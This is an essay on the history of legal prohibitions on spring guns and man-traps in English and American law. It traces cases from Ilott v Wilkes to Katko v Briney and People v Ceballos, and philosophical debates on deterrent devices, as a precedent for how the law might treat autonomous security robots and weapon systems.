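# Legal prohibitions on automated deadly force as precedent for autonomous security and weapon systems

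## Spring guns and the court cases that restricted them

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire when a person touches a wire, door or other trigger, with nobody at the gun. American courts also call it a trap gun or set gun. English landowners used spring guns mainly against poachers, while American farmers, shopkeepers and householders used them against thieves. Parliament made most uses of them a crime in 1827. American courts mostly reached a similar result case by case over the following century and a half, with exceptions, above all for burglary.

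The judges in these domestic tort and criminal cases had to decide how the law should treat a device that wounds or kills while the person who installed it is somewhere else. Armed robots and autonomous weapons raise that question again, although the judges were not thinking about armies.

### The devices and their victims

A man-trap was a large steel trap, usually toothed, that closed on the leg of anyone who stepped in it. The spring gun covered more ground and was more widely used. North Herts Museum describes a gun attached to several wires stretched at right angles. When a person knocked a wire, the gun swung towards it and fired. Makers also sold "humane" versions, including a toothless trap that held the poacher until someone came with a key and a gun that carried no live bullets. Museum of Cornish Life's *Museum Research* (2025) dates most use of man-traps to the years from 1770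 to the 1820s.

The use of spring guns was still growing in the decade after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Hudson Gurney, a member of Parliament, told the House of Commons in 1825 that the guns were a very modern introduction and had lately become much more common, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The growth stemmed from the game laws, which restricted hunting to people with a substantial income from land. The laws left no lawful way to supply the market with pheasants and hares, so poachers supplied it. A landowner with a large preserve could pay gamekeepers to watch it at night or could set guns, which cost less. William Duncombe defended the guns in the Commons by saying that landowners of middling means could not keep twenty or thirty gamekeepers as the great estates did (Hansard, March 1827). Market gardeners near London also wanted the guns, or at least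 the appearance of having them, to keep boys out of walled gardens (Hansard, May 1827). Even so, Charles Tennyson, who led the campaign for a ban in the Commons, estimated that no more than one landowner in 20,000 used them.

Speakers on both sides of the 1827 debate largely agreed about who got shot. Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, feared that a ban would increase crime, but he believed that poachers seldom or never suffered and that the guns mostly hit innocent people or the keepers who had set them. Charles Barclay set spring guns himself but secretly had the shot removed. The first person to trip one of his wires was his own under-keeper, who was chasing a woodcock and lay expecting to die until he realised he was unhurt. In the House of Lords, Lord Suffield listed a gamekeeper in Warwickshire shot by his own gun, a farm boy shot at midday while driving sheep out of a wood, and a gentleman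 who had shot his own father. He guessed that nine victims in ten were innocent, perhaps ninety-nine in a hundred.

Nobody produced a count, and Suffield was the bill's sponsor in the Lords. Defenders of the guns explained the lack of wounded poachers by saying that fear kept them away. Lord Wharncliffe said in the same debate (Hansard, 4 April 1827) that one of his keepers had been murdered before he began to set guns and that he had had no conflicts since. But poachers kept visiting Barclay's woods despite the guns, and he could not remember one being hit.

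### The legal terms

A trespasser is someone who enters land without permission or any other legal right. The word covers both an armed robber and a child who climbs a fence to get a ball. The setter is the person who installs or switches on a device that will later use force without further action from them.

Someone injured by a device can sue the person who set it for money under tort law (civil liability). The state can also prosecute the setter for the same shot and seek punishment (criminal liability).

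In either kind of case the setter may claim a privilege, meaning a legal justification, such as self-defence, that makes otherwise wrongful force lawful. The dispute in the spring-gun cases is nearly always over a privilege to use deadly force, which is force intended or likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. In older decisions the answer often depends on whether the intruder was committing a felony, the graver class of crime, or only a misdemeanour or a simple trespass. The felony that mattered most was burglary, which under the common law, the law that judges build up through their decisions, meant breaking into a dwelling at night to commit a felony inside.

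### England: Ilott, the 1827 Act and Bird

In 1817 the English Court of Common Pleas heard *Deane v. Clayton*, a claim for a dog that had run onto a spear while chasing a hare through the defendant's land. The judges split evenly and gave no judgment. Three years later the Court of King's Bench decided *Ilott v. Wilkes*, which Justice Sherman describes fully in *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut decision of 1840. The plaintiff in *Ilott* was gathering nuts in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns. He knew about the guns, but he trod on a wire and the shot severely injured him.

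The judges found for the owner, although they accepted that he could not lawfully have used a dangerous weapon on a man picking nuts had he been there himself. Justice Holroyd reasoned that someone who walks in with express notice of the guns fires them himself, so the shot was the plaintiff's own act. Justice Best relied on necessity. An owner who is present can ask a trespasser to leave and then push him out, but an absent owner can do neither, and Best thought that only the terror of such instruments could then protect the land. He also argued that gentlemen who could not preserve their game would not live in the country, so the poor would lose their kindness and the government its unpaid magistrates.

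Readers soon disagreed about how much *Ilott* had settled. Tennyson thought it applied only to trespassers who had notice of the guns, and he could quote the Lord Chief Justice, who had said he was not deciding the case of a person with no warning. Others took it as general permission to defend enclosed land with spring guns.

Suffield introduced a bill to ban spring guns in 1825. It passed its second reading in the Commons by 35 votes to 27 but did not become law. The reformers tried again in 1827, and the Commons voted 104 to 42 to take the bill forward. The version that reached the Lords covered only woods and plantations, and several peers objected that banning spring guns in certain places would imply that they were lawful everywhere else. Suffield then widened the bill to cover all places (Hansard, 5 April).

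The next day the Marquis of Lansdowne moved to exempt the inside of houses. According to Hansard, he argued that the exemption followed from the bill's own principle. The bill forbade people to do indirectly what they had no right to do directly, he said, but householders had a right to meet a violent break-in with violence, and a family would know where its own guns stood. Suffield replied that a householder who shot an intruder he found in the drawing-room, when the intruder was willing to surrender, would be guilty of murder. He also asked what would happen to sleepwalkers, and mentioned a man who had shot himself, his wife and his daughter with a gun he had set. Lansdowne's exemption passed by 39 votes to 17. An attempt to add hot-houses and other buildings failed by two votes.

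Hansard's *spring guns bill* covers the last debate in the Lords, where Lord Ellenborough argued against a ban. He said the guns were meant to deter theft, and that hitting an innocent man served that purpose as completely as hitting a guilty one. The Lords passed the bill by 28 votes to 19.

The Spring Guns Act 1827 made it a misdemeanour to set a spring gun, man-trap "or other engine calculated to destroy human life" or to inflict grievous bodily harm, with intent to injure a trespasser or anyone else who came into contact with it. It exempted devices set in a dwelling house, for its protection, between sunset and sunrise. (An 1861 statute carries the offence forward today, with the same exemption.)

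In May 1828 the Court of Common Pleas decided *Bird v Holbrook*, the case that *Ilott* had left open. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun with wires about fifteen inches above the ground and posted no notice. Bird, who was nineteen according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him badly above the knee. The court ruled for Bird. Best, who had defended spring guns in *Ilott* and was now Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, helped to decide against Holbrook, who had given no warning. Justice Burrough gave a broader reason, saying that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly," and that Holbrook could not even have taken Bird into custody had he been there.

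### American courts before 1900

The first American appeal court to rule on a spring gun allowed its use. In Kentucky, a clerk and storekeeper named Combs had charge of a brick warehouse full of valuable goods. Someone kept entering it at night and stealing, despite good doors and locks, and Combs could not catch the thief. He set up a loaded gun inside with a string tied to the trigger. An enslaved man broke into the warehouse "in the dead hour of the night", pushed against the string and was killed. Gray, who owned the man under Kentucky law, sued Combs for the man's value.

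In *Gray v. Combs* (1832), Judge Nicholas rejected the argument that the killing should count for no more than the killing of an ox. He wrote that whether the act was lawful did not depend on whether the case was civil or criminal. He also conceded that killing by indirect means is as blameworthy as killing by hand, but Combs won because Nicholas thought that killing the thief by hand would have been lawful too. In his view, the right to defend one's property came from nature and was limited only by necessity and by any restrictions society had imposed. Combs had no legal process to use against an unknown thief and no duty to hire a guard. Nicholas wrote that the rule should expose white and enslaved intruders to the same danger. He limited the decision to a strong, locked building that an intruder had to enter before the gun could fire, and he suggested that the legislature might set proper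 bounds for such devices.

Other states adopted rules between *Ilott* and an outright ban. In New York, *Loomis v. Terry* (1837) allowed dangerous devices only where the owner gave notice and did no more than was necessary. In Connecticut's *Johnson v. Patterson*, a man warned his neighbour, then scattered poisoned meal on his own land and killed the neighbour's trespassing fowls. Sherman used the case to criticize *Ilott*. He traced the English rule to the game laws and to a feudal society that Connecticut did not share. He also denied that a warned trespasser fires the gun, because the trespasser hopes to avoid being shot, while the owner set the gun to shoot him. But he expressly left open the question of burglary and other felonies. Connecticut's judges addressed that question in *State v. Moore* (1863), holding that setting a spring gun on one's own premises was not unlawful in itself,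 but became unlawful where the owner would not have been justified in killing the intruder in person.

Iowa's first case came in 1873. A vineyard owner who had been losing grapes set a spring gun with cords that an intruder would disturb, and told nobody. The gun severely wounded a man who entered at night and who testified that he had come to ask permission to take some grapes. In *Hooker v. Miller*, Chief Justice Beck was willing to assume that the man had come to steal them, but still upheld the verdict in the man's favour. Taking grapes without permission was a misdemeanour, and an owner could not resist a misdemeanour of that sort with means dangerous to life. The owner also argued that the intruder had been careless of his own safety, but Beck answered that nobody can take care against a danger he does not know about. Beck left open whether a warning would have protected the owner,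 though he remarked that the authorities he had seen seemed to support that defence.

### Katko v. Briney and People v. Ceballos

The best-known American decision, Chief Justice Moore's opinion in *Katko v. Briney* (1971), came from the same court ninety-eight years later. Bertha Briney had inherited an Iowa farmhouse in 1957, and nobody lived in it afterwards. For ten years people broke in, smashed windows, took household items and made a mess. Bertha and her husband Edward boarded up the doors and windows and put up "no trespass" signs. On 11 June 1967, three days after the latest break-in, they tied a loaded 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it to hit an intruder in the stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They nailed tin over the bedroom window so that nobody could see the gun from outside,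 and they posted no warning about it.

Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station seven miles away, thought the house was abandoned. He and a friend had already taken old bottles and fruit jars from it, which they considered antiques, and on the evening of 16 July they returned for more. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his right leg above the ankle, including part of the shinbone. He spent forty days in hospital and about a year in a cast, and his leg was permanently deformed. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages, to compensate for the injury, and $10,000 in punitive damages, to punish and deter.

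The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the judgment. Moore stressed that the case was not about defending a home or a family, since the Brineys lived several miles away. He approved the trial judge's instruction that an owner may set such a gun only against someone who is committing a felony of violence or one punishable by death, or who is endangering human life. Breaking into an empty house met none of these conditions. The court did not decide whether punitive damages were proper in such a case, because the Brineys' lawyers had not challenged them at trial. The $10,000 in punitive damages therefore stood, but *Katko* is not authority for or against them.

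Justice Larson dissented, arguing that the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone, because both had said they wanted only to frighten intruders away. He thought an owner without that intent should be liable only for negligence. The evidence gave the Brineys' claim little support. Edward Briney admitted that he had set the gun because he was "mad and tired of being tormented", and he never explained why he had loaded it and pointed it at the door if he meant only to frighten people.

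*Katko* was a civil case, but Moore also listed earlier prosecutions of people who had set spring guns. In Virginia, a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe-repair shop. In Missouri, a gun attached to the window of a chili stand killed a boy. Courts in South Carolina and Washington upheld convictions for manslaughter and murder after spring guns killed intruders in unoccupied buildings.

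A California court considered criminal liability for spring guns in 1974. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, sometimes slept in the garage, and kept about $2,500 worth of property there. In March 1970, someone stole tools from his home. On 12 May he found pry marks on a garage door, and the next day he mounted a loaded .22 calibre pistol inside, aimed at the centre of the doors and wired to fire when a door opened a few inches. On the afternoon of 15 May, two boys aged sixteen and fifteen came back while no one was home. Neither had a gun or knife. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the bullet hit him in the face. He survived and testified that he had wanted musical equipment to sell to pay off a debt, but was not sure he would have stolen anything.

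A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), Justice Burke wrote for a unanimous court that upheld the conviction. Ceballos had argued that he could use a spring gun to shoot a burglar because he could lawfully have done so in person. Many earlier courts had recognised an exception of that kind for people who set spring guns. Burke refused to adopt it in criminal cases, and added that it would not have protected Ceballos anyway, because nobody was home and so the burglary threatened no one with death or serious injury.

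Burke acknowledged that courts disagreed about this. Decisions in Alabama, Connecticut and Missouri had treated burglary as grave enough in itself to justify a deadly device. Judges in South Carolina and Washington had suggested that an empty dwelling was different, without having to decide the point. The *Second Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, allowed deadly force against some felonies that involve breaking into a dwelling, and Burke openly departed from it. The law therefore moved unevenly from permission to prohibition. An English court allowed the guns in 1820 and Parliament banned most of them in 1827, yet Kentucky's judges upheld one in 1832 in an opinion that quoted the new English Act. Courts turned against guns set to protect grapes, game or old bottles much sooner and more uniformly than they turned against guns set for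 burglars.

### The reasons the courts gave

Judges and legislators who restricted spring guns gave several different reasons, often in the same paragraph:

- Human life and limb are worth more than property. Moore and Burke both start from this.
- The injury is out of all proportion to the wrong. Beck wrote that minor lawbreakers should not suffer "barbarous punishments", and Lord Althorp told the Commons in 1827 that the guns put mutilation or death in place of the penalty for a trespass.
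- Nobody may do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. Burrough decided *Bird* on this ground, and Lansdowne used the same idea to defend the exemption for houses.
- With nobody at the gun, nobody can see who has come or decide to hold fire. Burke named children, firefighters and police officers among the people at risk. Suffield had said in 1825, in a speech that Hansard preserves, that a man with his finger on the trigger "might still relent".
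- The victim had no warning. This counted heavily in *Bird* and in *Hooker*.
- The setter intended the injury and is therefore the one who caused it, whoever touched the wire. Sherman argued this at length against Holroyd.
- Punishment belongs to the courts. Sherman contrasted trial by jury with a death inflicted "without the interposition of any intelligent being".
- Guilt should not depend on luck. Burke objected, for criminal law only, to a rule that would excuse or convict the setter according to who happened to open the door.

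Those who allowed spring guns argued that a warned trespasser chose to take the risk, that an absent owner had no other protection, that people had a natural right to defend their property, and that fear of the guns deterred trespassers.

### Automatic, remote-controlled and autonomous devices

All the guns in these cases were automatic. An automatic device responds to a fixed physical event, such as a pull on a wire, whether the person who causes it is a burglar, a policeman or the owner's daughter. A remote-controlled weapon has a distant operator who decides on each use of force, usually while watching through a camera. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, typically by matching sensor data to a description of a target. The same armed machine can be remote-controlled in one setting and autonomous in another. The line between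 automatic and autonomous is harder to draw, because a gun that fires at anything warm is similar to a spring gun, and better sensors and software can gradually make it more selective.

In 1825, Tennyson asked the Commons to imagine that an owner who found it inconvenient to keep watch could leave behind a device that distinguished "the mischievous trespasser from others" and killed such a trespasser without warning or any chance to surrender. He challenged the defenders of spring guns to show how that owner differed from one who shot the trespasser himself. If they could not, he said, the crime was the same, and using a gun that could not distinguish between people made it worse.

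## Human life against property: proportionality, deterrence and warnings

The courts' most basic objection to spring guns had little to do with wires and triggers. It came from a general rule about when anyone may kill or maim, which amounts to a short argument:

1. Deadly force is lawful only against a threat of death or serious bodily harm.
2. Someone who merely steals or trespasses does not threaten death or serious bodily harm.
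3. So deadly force is unlawful against a mere thief or trespasser, whether a person or a machine delivers it.

In *Katko*, Moore quoted William Prosser, whose textbook was the standard American work on torts. Prosser wrote that the law had always placed "a higher value upon human safety than upon mere rights in property", so an owner could use deadly force only if the intruder also threatened his safety seriously enough to justify self-defence. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, which Moore also quoted, even an owner who sees the intruder about to come in and understands the situation perfectly has no privilege to shoot unless he faces such a threat.

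The device appears only in the third step of the argument, and how it works does not affect the conclusion. A spring gun that never mistook a firefighter for a thief would still be unlawful against the thief, so better sensors may resolve other objections to spring guns but not this one.

The rule still allows owners to use lesser force. Getzler's *Use of Force in Protecting Property* describes a long-standing common-law policy that lets anyone use force to repel or arrest a criminal who threatens property. Proportionality requires that defensive force not be excessive for the harm threatened. The force allowed usually increases with the threat, so an owner may do more to stop a determined thief than to stop a child taking apples. But defending property does not justify deadly force, however much the goods are worth. Getzler adds that if an owner uses excessive force and kills someone, some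 common-law countries treat the killing as murder, while others reduce it to manslaughter because the owner made a grievous miscalculation.

### Burglary and the "forcible and atrocious" crimes

Burglary is a hard case for the second premise, because a burglar may intend only to steal and still be dangerous to anyone who wakes up. California's penal code justified killing someone to resist an attempt to commit "a felony", which, read literally, favoured the owner. In *Ceballos*, Burke rejected the literal reading because the number of felonies had grown and many of them put nobody in physical danger. He read the code in light of the common law, which had come to allow deadly force only against a "forcible and atrocious" crime.

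Burke's examples were murder, mayhem (maiming), rape and robbery. He explained that human life is in danger in these crimes, or the law presumes that it is. The list therefore applied the first premise by using the name of the crime as a proxy for the danger. Robbery is on the list and ordinary theft is not, because a robber takes property from a person by force or fear.

Burglary was also on the list when it meant breaking into a dwelling at night. California's modern offence was far wider, so a burglary no longer necessarily put anyone in danger. Burke discussed one earlier case in which the alleged burglars were boys trying to steal petrol at a mine, and another in which two people had broken into a closed café. Burke therefore asked whether the character and manner of the particular burglary gave reasonable cause to fear death or serious harm, and concluded that a break-in at an empty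 garage did not.

This test can also work against people who use force to protect themselves. Burke took it from *People v. Jones*, in which a woman who had killed her husband argued that he was about to commit the felony of beating her. The court based its decision on how badly she had reason to fear he would hurt her, not on whether the beating would be a felony.

### The owner whom the law cannot protect

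Nicholas, who upheld the warehouse gun in *Gray v. Combs*, rejected the first premise. The opposing lawyer had relied on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, who wrote that nobody may kill to prevent a crime unless that crime was punishable by death. Nicholas pointed out that Kentucky no longer executed people for robbery or rape, so Blackstone's rule would have made it unlawful to kill a highway robber or a rapist to stop him.

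Nicholas thought Blackstone had confused punishment with defence. Courts impose penalties after the crime, mainly to deter, so a legislature can make them mild, but a victim's defence has to work at once. Modern law also makes this distinction. Finkelstein (1999) observes in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that a person may kill to prevent a rape, although death would be too severe a punishment for rape.

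Those examples all involve violence against people, so Nicholas turned to Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century writer on natural law, to extend the right to cover goods. Courts can normally repair the loss of a stolen purse by making the thief return it. But Rutherforth argued that if nobody knows who the thief is, the loss becomes irreparable by accident. The owner then gets no help from civil society, and he regains the right he would have had in a state of nature to use whatever means are necessary.

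Combs was in that position, and the Brineys could claim to have been in a similar one. Edward Briney testified that he had complained repeatedly to the sheriffs of two counties before he set his gun. There was a public outcry after the jury found against the Brineys, and Iowa's legislature narrowly defeated a bill, modelled on a recent Nebraska law, to authorise deadly force in defence of property.

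Rutherforth's argument shows that such an owner has a real grievance, and perhaps a claim against the state that failed to protect him. But it shows only that his loss is permanent, which does not make a jar of old bottles any more valuable. The argument also has no clear limit, since it would cover a vineyard owner who could not identify the person taking his grapes. Nicholas avoided that result only by declining to say how far the right extended beyond a locked warehouse.

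Justice Larson's dissent in *Katko* raised a different problem, that the phrase "mere property" belittles what some owners stand to lose. He wrote of an owner whose building holds "his life's accumulations", the tools of his livelihood and his treasured antiques. For someone without savings or insurance, losing all this may undo decades of work. Larson's objection concerned the Brineys' intent, and he did not claim a right to kill to protect such property. He even accepted automatic liability for injuring a mere trespasser, because the owner then has little to lose and the victim may well be a child.

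In *Allison v. Fiscus* (1951), a thief who broke into a warehouse set off two sticks of dynamite that the owner had buried under the doorway. Ohio's Supreme Court held that a jury should decide whether the trap was reasonable and necessary force against someone committing a felony.

### Posner's economic analysis

Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a federal judge, wrote about the Briney case in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971), before Iowa's Supreme Court had decided it. He asked which legal rule would minimize the total cost of theft, protection and injury. He weighed the thefts that a deadly device deters and the money it saves on guards and locks against the injuries to people who enter for innocent or trivial reasons and the useful activities they give up for fear of being shot. He treated *Bird v Holbrook* as a conflict between two legitimate activities,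 growing tulips and keeping peafowl. A spring gun protected the tulips cheaply but made it dangerous to fetch a bird that had strayed.

Suppose that a gun in a remote barn prevents $3,000 of theft a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of maiming an innocent visitor. If we ignore injuries to thieves, the gun is worth having only if the cost of such an injury is below $3 million. If a better lock costing $500 a year would stop the same thefts, the gun saves only the price of the lock, and the injury would have to cost less than $500,000.

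Posner wanted courts to ask whether the owner had acted reasonably, given the value of the property, its location, any warning, the deadliness of the device, the trespasser's own care and the cost of protecting the property by other means. He rejected both a flat permission and a flat ban because the answer changes with the facts. He could partly defend the result of the English Act of 1827 because it exempted houses at night, when a break-in is most dangerous and an innocent visitor is least likely.

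This approach has a practical weakness because it depends on somebody supplying the numbers. Nobody in the parliamentary debates of the 1820s could say how many thefts the guns prevented or how many people they hit. The first estimate comes from the person who sets the gun, who gains from it and bears none of the risk that it will shoot a stranger.

There is a deeper disagreement about whether deterrence should count at all. An owner who defends a shooting by pointing to the thieves it will discourage is using the person he shot as an example to others. Finkelstein rejects this reasoning because she thinks respect for individual rights requires each act of violence to be justified in relation to the person who suffers it, and a general benefit to society does not provide that justification.

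The choice between Posner's test and Prosser's rule matters more as machines improve. A gun that could reliably tell a burglar from a boy chasing a bird would avoid much of the harm that Posner weighed against its use, so his test might well permit it. Prosser's rule would still prohibit it if it guarded only property.

### Warnings and consent

The judges in *Ilott v. Wilkes* thought that a warning could defeat an injured trespasser's claim. They relied on the old maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (a willing person suffers no legal wrong). They reasoned that the nut-gatherer had accepted the danger by going in knowing about the guns, so he could not complain of his injury.

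This reasoning conflates accepting a risk of harm with permitting someone to cause that harm. A skier accepts the risk of an avalanche but does not give anyone permission to start one. Similarly, the nut-gatherer may have accepted some chance of being shot without giving the owner a right to shoot him.

Nicholas also said that the English judges had conceded that notice would not have protected the owner from liability if setting the guns had been unlawful in the first place. He concluded that notice had not decided the case. On that reading, the court first had to decide whether an owner may use deadly force to protect nuts and game, and the plaintiff's consent could not settle that question.

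In *Bird v Holbrook*, eight years later, Bird's right to damages for his injuries depended on whether he had received notice of the gun. Chief Justice Best stressed that Holbrook had kept it secret because he thought that giving notice would stop him from catching the thief. This secrecy hurt Holbrook's case in two ways. Bird could not have accepted a danger he knew nothing about, and Holbrook could not say that he had only wanted to keep people out, because a hidden gun deters nobody until it has shot someone or people hear about it.

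Some lawyers inferred that a sign would have protected Holbrook. Larson mentioned authorities that would free someone who set a device from liability if the intruder ignored an adequate warning. Under the *Restatement* passage that Moore quoted, however, an owner cannot gain a privilege to use a deadly device by announcing that he will use it, because he could not lawfully inflict the same injury in person, "even after request".

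The *Restatement* has the better argument. Suppose that an owner has no right to shoot a man for taking bottles, the owner puts up a sign saying that he will shoot, and the man takes the bottles. The owner has only added a sign, and people cannot give themselves new rights over others by announcing that they intend to exercise them. If they could, an owner could attach any penalty he liked to any trespass by posting a sign.

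A warning still keeps some innocent people away, is evidence that whoever set the device did not want to hurt anyone, and may show that the person who ignored it was careless.

### Spikes, broken glass, barbed wire and dogs

Owners have long put spikes and broken glass on top of walls, and farmers string barbed wire across open country. The law generally tolerates these defenses even though they injure people while the owner is away, so a defender of spring guns can fairly ask why the law treats spring guns differently.

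One possible answer is that a person who climbs a spiked wall injures himself. Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, gives the example of a thief who falls while climbing to a ninth-floor balcony to steal a flowerpot. The owner has not caused the fall. Nino follows the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who trace the cause of a harm back to the last voluntary act before it, which here is the thief's decision to climb.

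That test does not distinguish a fence from a spring gun with a sign beside it. A trespasser who knows about the gun and walks into the wire has also performed the last voluntary act, which is roughly what Justice Holroyd said in *Ilott*. Nino accepts this consequence for private devices, and sees no reason for a liberal state to protect people from dangers they knowingly choose while doing something they have no right to do. But he thinks a state must not itself set up a device that leaves society with more harm than it would otherwise suffer, whoever performs the last act.

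A better explanation for the law is that a fence protects property by obstructing people, even if nobody ever gets hurt, while a spring gun protects it only by shooting people or making them afraid of being shot. The *Restatement* condemns devices "whose only purpose is to inflict death or serious harm", a description that does not fit a wall with glass on it.

Barbed wire also causes less serious injuries than a spring gun. It usually tears clothes and skin, which is not deadly force. Another section of the *Restatement* allows protective devices that are neither intended nor likely to cause death or serious injury, if they are reasonable and either customary or made known to likely intruders. A climber can also see and feel the spikes and stop halfway. His injuries get worse as he keeps climbing, whereas a spring gun can kill him the first time he touches the tripwire.

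So the line does not run simply between still objects and moving ones. A covered pit with stakes at the bottom never moves, but it is a concealed weapon. A gun in plain view behind a painted line is not a barrier, since it leaves the way open and shoots whoever takes it. An electric fence that can kill on contact is a harder case, because it is a visible obstacle that also delivers deadly force. (Some prisons use such fences.)

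A guard dog is more like a weapon than a fence because it moves, chooses a target and attacks. But it barks, it usually wounds rather than kills, and a handler can call it off. Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975 requires a warning notice at every entrance. It also requires a capable handler to be on the premises and in control of the dog, unless the dog is secured so that it cannot roam.

### Automatic retaliation announced in advance

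Two American philosophers used imaginary machines to argue that announcing a threat can justify more than courts have allowed. *The Doomsday Machine* (Alexander, 1980) describes a satellite that detects every crime and can determine the offender's state of mind. It immediately disintegrates any offender who knew the act was a crime and had no excuse or justification, whether the crime was murder or deliberate overparking. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime.

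Alexander expects readers to find this excessive, so he offers easier cases. A burglar telephones a householder to say that he has a weak heart and may die if he has to search for the valuables. The householder hides them anyway, and comes home to find the burglar dead. In another case, a man who cannot swim writes to a castle owner, promising to break in and demanding that the owner drain the moat. Few people think that either owner has punished anyone excessively or has a duty to make the crime safer. Alexander argues that these cases have the same structure as the satellite case, because in each one a wrongdoer knowingly sets off a danger that threatens nobody innocent. He then varies the satellite so that it misses two crimes in three, or kills a year after the crime. The people he asked informally did not think that either change mattered.

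Alexander concludes that preventing crime and giving criminals what they deserve are separate enterprises with separate rules. Proportionality governs what criminals deserve. Prevention requires only that the person had no right to do the act (the wrongful act principle) and had adequate notice of the harm that would follow (the notice principle). Someone who goes ahead anyway has made a poor but fair gamble. Alexander accepts that, on this view, if five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn, the sheriff may put a machine gun on the roof, tell them that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave, even if his deputies could have carried them away.

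If Alexander is right, the first premise of the life-over-property argument is false. His argument does not justify what Holbrook and the Brineys did, because they gave no notice. He also assumes devices that never harm anyone who is ignorant, mistaken or excused, and no spring gun has ever met that condition. A machine that could detect people, classify them and warn them might come closer, so his argument is more relevant to such a machine than to a spring gun.

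We can accept the easier cases without accepting the machine gun, because they support it less than they seem to. Hiding valuables on a shelf is not a use of force, and a moat is a visible obstacle that would keep people out even if nobody drowned. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, considers a later version in which Alexander protects his rose bushes with sharks. Cogley replies that moving the roses to an island already surrounded by sharks uses an existing hazard, while building a shark-filled moat creates a new one.

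Finkelstein objects that Alexander's two principles would let people justify almost any violence by threatening it first, provided they were trying to prevent some wrong. She adds that threats are themselves coercive and have their own limits. A parent probably may not threaten a child with a severe beating to get them to go to bed, even if the parent never carries it out. Alexander quotes a related point from the philosopher Alan Goldman, that a society does not justify cutting off thieves' hands by warning them first. Alexander answers that Goldman merely asserts this, but Alexander's own case also rests on intuitions about examples, and the sunbathers example is unconvincing.

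Nino doubts that any scheme of prevention can be justified if it causes more harm than it prevents, as the machine gun would if a few sunbathers refused to leave the grass. Nino was replying to a second article by Alexander, *Consent, punishment, and proportionality* (1986), which criticises theories that base punishment on the offender's consent. Alexander argues that if an offender's knowing choice were all that mattered, any penalty would be legitimate, however severe. Defenders of the life-over-property rule can agree, and they take this as a reason to think that the limit comes from the value of the offender's life, which his choice does not cancel.

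Alexander also raises a problem for his own view. A castle owner comes home to find crocodiles in his moat attacking a trespasser who had been warned. The owner has a whistle that would call them off. If he must blow it, then he may let the trespasser die only if he has made himself unable to help, and Alexander sees that this would give people a strong incentive to build machines that nobody can stop. He does not settle the question, but it is hard to see how an owner could improve his moral position by throwing away the whistle.

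Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, reached a more moderate conclusion by a similar route. He based the state's right to punish on the right of self-protection. People may protect themselves by threatening would-be attackers, and he argued that they could also set up devices that identify and punish offenders automatically. In his view, making a threat and then carrying it out by hand is morally equivalent to using such a device, so punishment is justified too.

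Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, explains why the step about devices is attractive. Switching on a device lowers the probability that innocent people will be harmed, and it harms nobody by itself. It raises only the probability that a person will be harmed if they attack. Attackers have no right to attack, so they lose nothing they were entitled to. Farrell still requires the programmed penalty to be roughly proportionate to the crime, and he calls Alexander's single penalty of death for every offence "very odd".

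The main dispute about Quinn's argument concerns its step from harm inflicted by a device to harm inflicted by a person. Farrell points out that someone who sets a device makes one decision, while someone who makes an ordinary threat must decide again when the other person ignores it. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom threatens to kill the other if attacked. The other attacks and fails, then has a complete change of heart and will never be dangerous again. Killing him now would protect nobody. Farrell thinks it would be wrong, at least if we set aside the idea that he deserves it, even though installing a machine that killed him automatically would have been permissible. Finkelstein likewise objects that the machine obscures the difficult question of how to justify the later act of violence. Cogley adds that people who deploy such devices only foresee the harm, while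 people who punish intend it.

If Farrell is right, a device may sometimes lawfully do what its owner could not do in person. That contradicts Justice Burrough's maxim in *Bird* that nobody may do indirectly what he may not do directly. But Farrell's example is an attempted murder. An argument that starts from self-protection does not justify threatening death over bottles or tulips, because the owner could not lawfully have killed to protect them.

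According to *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* (Otsuka, 1996), Quinn also denied that an aggressor may be punished solely because doing so will deter other attacks, since that would use the aggressor as a mere means. Otsuka disagrees. Lord Ellenborough's 1827 defence of spring guns would clearly fail Quinn's test, because Ellenborough was willing to let the guns hit innocent people as long as they deterred thieves.

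### A robot's order to halt

Unlike a spring gun, a security robot with a loudspeaker can speak to a person while that person can still turn back. This answers one of the complaints in *Bird* and *Hooker*, that the victim had no warning. A boy looking for a peafowl would probably stop, and a firefighter could explain why she was there.

An order also matters legally because the law often requires an owner to ask before using force. Finkelstein cites the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code for American states, under which people must usually ask for their property back, or tell an intruder to leave, before using force to recover belongings or land. A robot's order might satisfy that requirement and so allow modest force, such as blocking a corridor.

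Security robots weaken the old arguments for deadly force. In *Ilott*, Best thought that an absent owner needed the terror of spring guns because he could not ask a trespasser to leave, but an owner with a robot can do so. Nicholas and Rutherforth defended the owner who faced an unknown thief and could get no help from the courts. A robot with a camera may identify the thief and call the police while the thief is still in the building.

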